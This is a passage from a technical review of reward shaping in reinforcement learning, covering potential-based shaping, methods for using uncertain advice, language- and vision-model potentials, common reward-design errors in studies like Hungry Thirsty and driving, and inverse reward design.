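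Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much this matters in 160 PPO training runs. They registered the conditions, measurements and statistical tests beforehand and changed only the reward between conditions. The agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in either a wall or a strip of lava, and the layout changed on every attempt. The agent had no memory and saw only a patch of the grid, seven squares wide in some conditions and five in others. Each condition had ten runs of three million steps.

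One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest open path. A third condition gave a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance but no penalty for increasing it. The table shows the results for the lava task. "Success" is the success rate averaged over all of training, and "early deaths" is the share of attempts in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

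| Reward | Success, 7-square view | Success, 5-square view | Early deaths, 7-square view | Early deaths, 5-square view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward alone | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Straight-line potential, lowered beside lava | 0.47 | not tested | 56.3% | not tested |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% | 43.0% |
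| Bonus for progress only | 0.00 | not tested | 7.7% | not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped compared with the true reward alone. The evidence was borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and stronger with the narrower one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to success, although it too leaves the best policy unchanged.

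The agent's failures without shaping explain the contrast. After about 100,000 steps, it seldom died but mostly ran out of time, and in 88% of those timeouts it had never crossed the lava. It had trouble finding the gap in the lava. The shortest path leads through that gap, while the straight line usually leads into the lava.

The early deaths follow from the terminal rule, which sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends. Because the potential is negative everywhere else, stepping into lava can give a larger immediate reward than the best step forward, although dying never becomes the best policy. Early in training, the agent has no reliable estimate of later rewards, so the immediate reward has more influence on its choices. With the straight-line potential, early deaths more than doubled. Lowering the potential beside the lava did not reduce them.

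Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the death rates as exploratory, but they had predicted the increase from the formula, and the difference is large. The extra deaths waste only computing time in a simulation, but each one could mean a repair on a physical robot, and the invariance theorem does not rule that out.

None of the 20 runs that used the bonus for progress, ten on each task, learned to reach the goal. The trained agents moved in loops on almost every attempt. They also died less often early on than any other group, because they rarely went anywhere. The bonus distorted what the agents learned rather than slowing their learning, because they had found a good way to earn the reward as written. The straight-line potential used the same distances without this effect, so the potential-based form was useful even where it did not speed up learning.

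On the wall task, shaping had little room to improve learning. The true reward alone gave an average success of 0.89 with the wider view and 0.94 with the narrower view. With the narrower view, the straight-line potential lowered average success to 0.82, a statistically clear loss. The shortest-path potential lowered it further, to 0.65, because three of its ten runs never learned.

In those three runs the agent went round in loops until time ran out. Its total undiscounted reward on such an attempt was about 2.6, compared with 2.1 when it reached the goal. The cause looked like the one that keeps the corridor robot at the wall, because negative potentials give a small reward for every step, even one that leads nowhere. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential, which turned the small reward into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so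 shifting the potential does not always fix the problem, and the cause remains unknown. One possibility they raise is that a critic with such a narrow view cannot learn to predict the potential, which depends on where the agent is on the full map.

### A humanoid learning to run

Researchers have tested potential-based shaping mostly on small grids and simple control problems. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested it on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. The basic reward was for following speed and turning commands, with penalties for jerky or straining movements. The shaping rewards were for good posture, meaning an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. They trained ten policies with the basic reward alone, ten with an added bonus for good posture at every step, and ten with the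 same posture measures used as potentials.

All three groups performed similarly in the end, and the potentials sped up learning only marginally. But the potentials made the outcome more predictable, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for the direct bonus and 2.0 for the basic reward alone. The policies trained on the basic reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

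Direct bonuses and potentials differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight on each posture measure from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With a heavy direct bonus, the robot held its posture but ran less well. A bonus for staying upright was particularly harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Results with potentials were much less sensitive to the weights. Potentials also left the robot freer to depart from the designer's guess about height, and it ran at an average height of 0.639 metres, compared with 0.596 under the direct bonus.

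These were not exact potential-based rewards, however. The learner's discount rate was 0.99, but the researchers left the discount out of the shaping formula because training was unstable with it. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. Müller and Kudenko's analysis may explain the instability. With a positive potential and a discount rate of 0.99, a step that raises the potential by less than about 1% earns a negative shaping reward. The humanoid's controller acts 100 times a second, so many real improvements are probably that small.

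Without the discount, the humanoid's shaping reward equaled the exact form plus a direct posture bonus at a hundredth of the full bonus's strength. That small addition can change the best policy in principle, but it is a much weaker incentive than the full bonus.

### What a designer gives up

If shaping rewards must leave the best policy unchanged, the designer's hints can temporarily affect the order in which the learner tries things, but not what it finally aims for. This is a reasonable restriction if the learner can find the best policy by itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis's worm-hunting bird could not, and it ate far more with a permanent bonus for novelty, even though the bonus misstated the task.

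Some of the loss comes from the potential-based form rather than from invariance itself. *A Unified Framework* describes work by Forbes and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are far apart and novelty bonuses help the learner explore. When the researchers corrected the bonuses as potential-based shaping does, the learner did no better than without any bonuses. A looser correction, applied only where a bonus would make a worse action look as good as the best one, kept the benefit. It also preserves the best policies, but this guarantee is harder to check, because the proof assumes that training eventually settles on stable behaviour and the correction relies on the learner's estimates of which actions are best.

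A designer can also give the learner this knowledge without putting it in the reward. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly write rewards that may be biased. They gave a learner rough guesses of each state's value, which it used to decide how much to explore each state and to cap its own estimates. The researchers proved that this can greatly reduce the number of states the learner has to explore. For example, if it starts in the middle of a maze, good guesses let it ignore the half that leads away from the goal. The proof assumes that each state's true value is at most a fixed multiple of its guess, and the reduction shrinks as that multiple grows.

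## Putting unreliable advice into the reward

Someone watching the corridor robot is more likely to say "keep going forward" than to assign a number to every cell. This advice is about actions, whereas the potentials described so far are attached to states. The designer also can't be sure beforehand that the advice is right. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) sets three requirements for handling such advice. A method should accept any reward function as advice, leave the best policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. Adding the advice directly to the reward fails the second requirement, as the flat bonus in the corridor did.

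### Potentials that depend on the action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan took a first step in 2003 by letting the potential depend on the action as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a is the action the agent takes in state s, and a′ is the one it takes next. The terms cancel as before, but the remaining term, −Φ(s, a), depends on the agent's choice of action. Shaping therefore lowers the value of each action by that action's potential.

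Suppose the adviser gives stepping forward a potential of 1 everywhere and stepping back a potential of 0. In cell 3, next to the dock, stepping forward is worth 1 under the true reward, and stepping back is worth 0.81, because the robot can still return and dock. Shaping subtracts the potential from each value, leaving 0 and 0.81, so a robot that picks the higher value steps back, against the advice. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan fix this by adding the potential back when the robot chooses an action, which restores the values of 1 and 0.81. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that advice about actions is therefore sound in this form only if it also changes how the agent selects actions.

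In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta and colleagues show what can happen without this step. In CartPole, a version of the pole-balancing task, they used advice about whether to push the cart left or right as a potential and added the resulting shaping reward to the true reward. The agent scored 9 when the advice matched a known good policy and 500, the highest score in the comparison, when it matched a bad one. This happened because the shaping formula makes the recommended action look worse, and when there are only two actions, discouraging the wrong one steers the agent toward the right one.

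Fixed action potentials can also cancel the advice entirely. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an adviser who recommends the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the first state leads to the second and there is no discounting, an agent that follows the advice both times earns a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for the first step. The adviser would need to know which states follow which to correct for this.

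### Learning a potential that reproduces the advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues let the adviser name the extra reward directly. Write A(s, a) for the reward the adviser would like to give for action a in state s. The method looks for a potential whose discounted differences equal it:

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

Rearranging gives

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This is the equation for a value function, with −A in place of the reward, so a program can learn the potential by trial and error, just as it learns the values of actions. It keeps a second table of estimates for the potential, which starts at zero, and updates it using the negated advice as the reward. It updates the main table using the true reward plus the differences in the current potential. Both updates use Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose error uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next instead of the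 highest estimate.

In the corridor, suppose the advice is worth 0.5 for each step forward. If the robot always goes forward, the potentials for that action in cells 0 to 3 settle at −1.720, −1.355, −0.950 and −0.500. The first step then earns 0.9 × (−1.355) + 1.720 = 0.5, and the other three steps also earn 0.5, as the adviser intended.

The method did well in its first tests. On the 20-by-20 grid where a direct bonus had trapped the agent in a loop, it learned faster than an agent without advice. On a pole-balancing task with attempts of up to 10,000 steps, it averaged 9,181 steps over all of training, compared with 6,821 for adding the same advice directly to the reward and 3,122 for using no advice. The researchers had tuned the discount rate separately for each method. With one shared rate, the averages were 5,228, 3,405 and 3,122 respectively, so the ranking held but the advantage was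 smaller. They left inconsistent advice, which people would probably give, for later work.

### Why the best policy can still change

Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that their method preserves the best policy, but five years later Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that the argument fails. The original reasoning was that the leftover term is the initial potential, which is zero, so the agent has nothing to add back when it chooses an action.

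The leftover term depends on the potential at the time the sum of rewards begins. If the sum begins at the first step of training, the term is zero because the potential starts at zero. But the learner also estimates the return from every later visit to a state, and for a visit at time t the leftover term is −Φₜ(s, a). By then the potentials have moved away from zero by different amounts for different actions, so they can change which action looks best. Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials avoid this problem because they depend only on the state, so they shift the values of all actions in a state equally.

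The converse of the invariance theorem points to the same problem. No reward outside the potential-based form preserves the optimal policy in every task, and if the method works as intended, the learner ends up receiving the advice itself as a reward. Once the potentials settle, the corridor robot again receives the flat bonus of 0.5. From cell 3, stepping back, stepping forward again and then docking is worth 1.67, more than the 1.5 for docking immediately.

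The original experiments did not reveal this because all the advice in them was good. Behboudian and colleagues built a grid of four squares in which reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and an adviser added 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy. Raising the initial share of random moves from 10% to 30% or 50% made no difference.

Their correction adds the current potential back whenever the agent chooses an action. With it, the agent found the best policy despite the bad advice. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice.

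Good advice can backfire in the corridor. Suppose the robot steps forward from cell 0 for the first time, when both tables contain only zeros. The shaping reward is zero, so the main estimate for stepping forward stays at zero. In the second table, the negated advice and a learning rate of 0.1 lower the potential for that step to −0.05. The corrected rule adds the two numbers and gets −0.05, so the recommended step now looks worse than pushing against the wall, which the robot has not tried. Behboudian and colleagues explain that, in general, positive advice keeps lowering the potential, so its current value is lower than the earlier values that went into the rewards, and adding it back overcorrects.

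### Advising the choice of action, then withdrawing the advice

Behboudian and colleagues' own alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* or PIES, leaves the reward alone. One table, Q, learns from the true reward only. The other, Φ, learns from the negated advice as before. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The term −Φ(s, a) estimates how much advice reward the agent would collect from state s and action a onward. Its weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each attempt at the task, so the advice has no influence after C attempts.

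While ξ is near 1, the agent acts much as if the advice were part of the reward, and a corridor robot with the 0.5 bonus may well hover for a while. But Q never contains the advice, so a PIES agent doesn't have to unlearn estimates distorted by the bonus, as it would if the designer had put the bonus in the reward and then faded it out. Once ξ reaches zero, it is an ordinary learner with some experience. *A Unified Framework* accordingly classes PIES as guidance for choosing actions, with a guarantee that is exact only in the limit.

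In the four-square grid, PIES found the best policy with the bad adviser. With the good adviser, it learned only slightly faster than without advice, because an unadvised agent needs only a few attempts to learn the task. Good advice helped more clearly on the 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. The researchers tested bad advice only on the smallest task.

The choice of C is a weak point. For the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 and reported the best for each adviser, which was 5 for the bad one and 50 for the good one. A designer who could set C this way would already know whether the advice was worth having. A bad guess should slow learning without changing the policy the agent finally learns, provided training continues long enough after the advice has gone. Behboudian (2020), in a master's thesis of the same title, accepts that poor advice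 will probably hurt early learning even when the agent recovers.

*MIRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural networks. It adds guidance from a language model to PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. The weight on the guidance fades during training, and the true reward does not change.

### Learning how much weight the advice deserves

A fade-out schedule treats good and bad advice alike. Gupta and colleagues propose instead to learn from results how much the advice should count. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on a blended reward:

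blended reward = f(s, a) + u(s) × true reward + w(s) × advice

The weights u and w can differ from state to state. The term f and the discount rate used in training are also adjustable.

The method works on two levels. On the inner level, an ordinary learner trains on the blended reward until its policy settles. The outer level measures how much *true* reward that policy collects and adjusts the blend to increase it. If the advice leads to a worse policy, the outer level can reduce the advice's weight to zero or make it negative.

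Ignoring the advice may also lead to the best policy eventually, so the outer level must also favor blends that make learning easier. Gupta and colleagues do this by adding a small penalty for a high discount rate. A learner with a low discount rate gives most weight to the next few rewards, so it will do well on the true task only if those rewards favor the right actions. In the corridor, a robot that maximized only its next reward would walk all the way to the dock with the bonus of 0.5, but without the bonus it would have nothing to gain by moving until it was next to the dock.

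A shorter horizon can also remove a distortion. If the discount rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8, then with the 0.5 bonus, docking from cell 3 is worth 1.5 and hovering there is worth only 1.11, so docking remains the better choice. The outer level could therefore repair the corridor task by either shrinking the bonus or lowering the discount rate during training.

Training a fresh policy for every possible blend would be very slow. Gupta and colleagues use the fact that a settled policy has an average adjustment of zero. If the blend changes slightly, the policy's parameters must shift to bring the average adjustment back to zero:

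change in policy = −H⁻¹A × change in blend

A describes how the average adjustment changes with the blend, and H describes how it changes with the policy's parameters. H is very large for a neural network, so the method approximates the product without storing H. Each new round of training starts from the policy the last one reached.

The table shows the scores in two of the test tasks. In Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, the good advice rewarded pushes that build up energy, and the doubtful advice rewarded speed.

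| Use of the advice | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | Mountain Car, good advice | Mountain Car, doubtful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level method | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added directly to the reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding the advice directly to the reward worked slightly better than the two-level method when the advice was good, but it was disastrous in CartPole when the advice was bad. The two-level method avoided most of that loss. In a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal and a misguided bonus of 50 for entering the centre square, it learned to penalize the agent for entering that square. In another experiment, a simulated running robot received a penalty for the force it applied at its joints. When the penalty was quadrupled, the robot no longer learned anything from the plain sum of rewards,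 but it still learned with the two-level method.

The method depends on a trustworthy true reward, because the outer level judges the advice only by that reward. It would not help Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, which scores for every piece of dirt it collects. If the advice were "empty your dustbag on the carpet", following it would raise the score, so the outer level would increase its weight. The true reward can also be too sparse. If no policy ever reaches the goal, every blend of true reward and advice scores zero, and the outer level cannot compare them. BARFI begins by collecting experience with the plain sum of true reward and advice, which helps only if the advice leads to the goal at least occasionally.

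The method also lacks a theorem that it preserves the best policy, and it assumes that the inner learner converges. None of the adaptive shaping methods tabulated in *A Unified Framework* both selects its shaping by measured performance and guarantees an unchanged best policy. The review's author chose those methods to represent the field, so a method it omits may do both, and the review identifies no theoretical reason why one could not.

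### Potentials from language and vision models

Designers can now get advice cheaply from AI models, but its quality varies. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) reports that advice written by language models could make an agent alternate between a few actions or walk in a loop around a room. To measure the effect of quality, the researchers wrote three sets of advice by hand, from bad to best, and used each to set an agent's starting behaviour. On two tasks, all three agents reached similar returns within a million steps. On the third, where the order of subgoals matters most, the agent with the bad advice earned almost nothing for the first half million steps and levelled off near 0.1. The others started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. So bad advice can still hurt an agent's performance at the end of training, even when it only sets the starting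 behaviour.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model that takes both images and text. Given two camera pictures of a simulated robot arm, the model picks the one closer to a goal such as "open the drawer". A neural network learns to score pictures in agreement with these choices, and the scores serve as a potential. They depend only on the state, so they avoid the problem with action potentials. The researchers scaled the scores to stay below 0.9 so that the potential is always smaller than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

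The researchers checked the answers against the true positions of the objects in seven tasks. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, while always naming the same picture would have scored 49.5%. In the four tasks that used the model Ovis2, at least 80% of the answers favoured the second picture, although they had presented every pair in both orders.

Even so, the learned potential improved on the sparse true reward in every task, though only slightly in the two where the answers were no better than chance. In the button-pressing task, it even outperformed a hand-written reward that used object positions. Adding the network's scores directly to the reward instead interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks. Each comparison rests on five training runs per method.

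A further experiment, with 20 runs per setting, replaced the vision model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. More accurate answers led to faster learning, with clear gains starting at about 60% accuracy. When every answer was wrong, the agent tended to do worse than an unshaped agent at first, but it still learned the task and eventually did better. The researchers suggest that even misdirected shaping made the agent explore more. This supports the claim that a bad potential need not ruin the final policy. But if answers that are always wrong can help, a small gain from answers at chance level doesn't show that the vision model's answers contained any information about the task.

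The experiments measured speed and final performance, while the guarantee of an unchanged best policy comes from the earlier theorems. That guarantee is less certain here because the learner stores past moves and trains on them repeatedly, and the program recalculates the shaping reward for every stored move whenever the potential changes. The theorems cover each version of the potential separately, but they don't show that a learner will settle as the potential keeps changing. *A Unified Framework* therefore lists the guarantee as claimed by the researchers and not independently verified.

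*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* focuses on proof. A language model divides a task into subgoals and rates the agent's progress on the current one between 0 and 1, and this rating is the potential. The researchers checked the invariance theorem by calculation in a task with three states. The best policy was the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the true reward.

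They did not measure whether such ratings help. Shaping would have required about two language model calls per step, which was too slow on their computers, so they switched it off in the training runs. In those runs the language model supplied only the subgoals, and the agent succeeded in 9% of attempts, compared with 28% for an agent without subgoals. Each agent had only three short runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The agents given subgoals never advanced past the first one, because the model's phrasing didn't match the patterns the program used to detect completion.

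The proof also has a gap when the subgoal changes. The paper's formula uses the old subgoal to rate both the old state and the new state. The next step starts with a rating based on the new subgoal, so the two terms that should cancel do not. Suppose the robot is in cell 1 of the corridor, and the language model mistakenly makes "go to cell 0" the first subgoal and "go to the dock" the second. Suppose also that the ratings for the first subgoal are 0 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 0, and the rating for the second is 0 in cell 0. Stepping back to cell 0 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 that no later step cancels. The detour returns 0.9 + 0.66 = 1.56, while going straight to the dock returns 0.81, so the mistaken plan changes the best policy. Using the new subgoal to rate the new state closes the gap and reduces the detour's return to 0.66. The three-state check could not reveal this problem because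 its subgoal never changed.

### What the designer has to trust

The methods differ mainly in what must be right for the agent to end up with the intended policy.

| Method | What the designer has to trust | Likely effect of bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Potential over states, from a person or a model | The potential formula, and the learner's ability to find the best policy | Slower learning |
| Learned action potential (2015) | The advice | A different best policy |
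| The same, with the 2020 correction | The learner's ability to find the best policy | Slower learning, though good advice slowed it too |
| PIES | The fade-out schedule, and enough training afterwards | A poor start |
| Two-level method | The true reward, and the inner learner's ability to settle on a policy | A reduced weight on the advice, without a guarantee |

The form of the advice helps determine which method to use. People and vision models can often judge which of two situations is closer to success, which suits a potential over states. Advice about actions is better suited to PIES, because PIES influences the agent's choices without changing the reward. The two-level method can use either kind of advice, but it needs enough successful attempts to distinguish good advice from bad.

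When the advice conflicts with the true reward, all these methods except the flawed one put the true reward first. That is right if the adviser is mistaken about how to do the task. But somebody who shouts "stop" as the robot nears a staircase may have noticed something the designer left out of the reward function. If the true reward has no penalty for falling downstairs, PIES will still fade the warning out on schedule, and nothing in the two-level method's objective will favour keeping it.

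## How reward functions are written in practice, and common errors

All the methods described so far need someone to write a true reward worth protecting. Few designers write it separately from the shaping reward. Most write one reward function, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

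### Choosing a reward by its results

There is a respectable theory behind judging rewards by their results. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward that an agent learns to maximise from the *fitness* by which its designer judges it. The best reward for an agent is the one that leads it to the highest fitness, and this may not be the fitness measure itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for writing rewards, gives the definition as a formula:

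best reward = the R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

Here A(R) is the policy that learner A learns under reward R, F is the fitness of that policy, and E is the average over training runs. A learner with limited time or experience may do better under a reward other than the fitness measure, as the worm-hunting bird did with its novelty bonus.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. On each step it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The designer wants the agent to go hungry on as few steps as possible. The best policy is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to go to the food and eat.

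A candidate reward function assigns a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. Fitness, the designer's own measure, is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry. The researchers trained a Q-learner on every candidate and chose the one whose agent accumulated the most fitness over its lifetime. Booth and colleagues report that the chosen function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, 1 when it was fed and thirsty, and 0.5 when it was fed and not thirsty.

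Under this reward, an agent that has never eaten can already learn that drinking is useful, because drinking reduces the penalty for being hungry. The extra reward for being thirsty when fed is harmless, though it looks like a mistake. The agent cannot make itself thirsty, so it can seek out that reward only by eating more.

### Rewards that suit one learner

A reward that is best in this sense is best for a particular learner. To see how well such rewards work for other learners, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four states in Hungry Thirsty one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped combinations that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learners on each and ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. Then they changed one setting of the learner and ranked them again.

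They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The rankings at discount rates of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, which means barely more than half of all pairs were in the same order in both. The rankings at learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 had a correlation of 0.11. One reward function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other state. Over 1,000 runs, agents trained with it were fed for an average of about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps at a discount rate of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

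Some of this disagreement comes from the task rather than learning, because the discount rate is part of the task. But the learning rate does not affect the task, and its correlation was nearly as low. Each average covered only ten runs, so chance must have lowered both correlations.

The researchers also compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which all use neural networks, this time on 107 reward functions written by people. All 107 stated the task correctly, at least in easy layouts. The correlations between pairs of methods ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 was the designer's own measure, with no shaping.

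Reward tuning can make comparisons between learning methods unfair. If a team tunes the reward while developing its own method and then runs an older method on the same reward, the older method may perform worse only because the reward doesn't suit it.

### Thirty experts and a simple task

The 107 reward functions came from a study in which Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could in an hour. The participants, 17 of them doctoral students, came from four US research universities. They chose a learning method, its settings and a reward for each of the four states. Although all the available methods could learn from the designer's own measure, 97% of the participants shaped the reward.

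The researchers tested what each submitted reward function specified by calculating its best policy with a planning algorithm and counting how long that policy kept the agent fed. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had written a reward function that failed to encode the task. Slow or unlucky learning cannot explain these failures, because the test used a planner.

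One participant, P25, gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, and −1 for being both, which they considered the worst. P25 judged that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so they gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Each judgement sounds sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever.

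To see why, suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, as they are in opposite corners of the study's smaller grid. The agent has just drunk and reaches the food without becoming thirsty. It eats until it gets thirsty, which takes ten meals on average, then walks nine steps back and drinks. The trip takes 29 steps. The table compares it with 29 steps of drinking, assuming that an agent that keeps drinking never gets thirsty.

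| | Designer's measure | Best reward from the 2009 search | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total for the trip to the food | 10 | 4.95 | 2.65 |
| Total for staying at the water | 0 | −0.29 | 8.7 |

Under P25's reward, the meals add 8.65, but the walk back subtracts 9. Staying at the water earns 0.3 a step with no risk. Even if an agent that stayed there were thirsty on one step in ten, it would earn 4.93 over the same period. The trip in the table is also a lucky one, because on about three trips in five the agent gets thirsty before eating and has to turn back.

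Lowering the 0.3 to zero would not fix the reward, because the lucky trip would then total −0.35 and staying put would total 0. The heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty is also part of the problem, because the agent receives it on every step of the way back. The reward from the 2009 search also gives drinking a higher value than thirst, but both values are slightly negative. Only eating gives a positive reward, so the agent has no reason to linger at the water.

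P25 mistakenly scored each state by how good it is to be in, without adding up the reward the agent would collect by staying there. The agent learns to maximise that total. Of the 30 experts, 83% described choosing rewards by how good each state is, and only 30% mentioned accumulation or how often the agent would visit a state. Knox and Stone had earlier found similar short-sightedness in lay people who train agents with feedback.

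Another participant, P23, recognised the problem but did not avoid it. P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The reward function P23 submitted still gave 0.5 for that state. It worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

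The study also reports that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards, meaning they rejected a reward function that worked better than the one they submitted. This figure is less convincing than the one for misstated tasks. The researchers replaced each participant's learning method with three standard ones and counted the participant as overfitting if any rejected reward did clearly better than the submitted one with any of the three. A participant could therefore be counted for choosing a reward that suited their own method.

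### Rewards for driving

Unlike Hungry Thirsty, driving has no score that everyone agrees on, and mistakes have worse consequences. Knox and colleagues wrote eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to the 19 driving studies they had examined for reward shaping.

One check is whether the reward includes advice on how to drive, known as shaping. Thirteen studies used shaping, rewarding behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. Eight of these were among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined most closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or argued that shaping left the best policy unchanged. In one of them, which used a racing game, the researchers acknowledged that their car failed to find the best line partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

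Another check is whether the reward function ranks two drives in the order that people would agree on. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate the returns, seven wrongly gave the crash the higher return. A reward for progress can easily cause this error if the collision penalty is smaller than the reward for driving half the journey.

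The other two reward functions ranked these drives correctly, but a ranking doesn't show how much risk a reward tolerates. For that, the designer can look for the point at which a risky trip and staying parked are worth the same:

return for staying parked = p × return for a completed trip + (1 − p) × return for a crash

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up reward in which a completed trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Driving and parking have the same expected return when the probability of completing a trip is 5/6, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than five trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that threshold is one crash every 55 kilometres.

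Knox and colleagues compared the results for the published rewards with accident figures for American drivers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even under the most cautious reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that estimate and still count as acceptable. The calculation leaves out discounting, which most of the studies used in training, and it is unfair to the racing game, but the gaps are too large for either point to make the rewards good descriptions of acceptable driving.

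One reason to keep crash penalties small is that an unskilled learner facing a realistic penalty may correctly learn that not driving is its best option, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a learning problem, which the designer should solve without redefining the task. For example, the penalty can start small and grow to its true size as the car improves, so that the final policy is trained on the true reward.

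The remaining checks identify possible errors. A reward may leave out an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort, or count one twice, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both cover the same damage. Of the ten papers examined closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount rate, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run.

All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards used trial and error. This may be why none of the driving studies shows an agent going round in circles for reward. A designer who saw that would change the reward and try again. A reward that penalizes crashes too lightly is harder to notice, particularly in a simulator, where an agent that hasn't yet learned to drive crashes anyway.

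Knox and colleagues accept some trial and error in reward design. A designer can reasonably tune a separate shaping reward this way, because shaping is part of the learning method. It is also reasonable to correct the true reward when an agent's behaviour shows that the designer misunderstood the task. Booth and colleagues similarly advise defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learner.

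### Treating a written reward as evidence

Even careful designers forget things. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition. The paper deals with the designer's limitations, whereas Singh and colleagues had earlier studied what to do about the agent's.

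In one example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target and stay off the grass where it can. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, and writes a reward that works there. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes the reward literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava, and the shortest route may lead through it.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work where they test them. In symbols, the probability that a designer whose true reward is R* writes the reward R is proportional to

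exp(β × average return under R* of the behaviour that R produces in the test environment)

The number β represents how reliable the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward which true rewards could have led to it. It also has to account for how well the designer's other options would have scored, because otherwise a candidate that assigns a high reward to everything would always look likely.

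Alice's test maps contained no lava, so true rewards that penalise, ignore or favour lava all explain her written reward equally well. The robot is therefore uncertain about the true reward for lava. It plans for the worst case by giving each square the lowest reward that any of its sampled candidate reward functions assigns to it, so it goes around the lava.

In simulated maps with 5% lava, robots that reasoned this way entered it much less often than robots that took the reward literally. They also handled a case where two sensors had always given matching readings during testing, but lava then registered as the target on one of them. The robots headed for a target that registered on both. The advantage persisted when the robots had no lava detector and received only raw measurements, but all robots did worse when a classifier had first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target.

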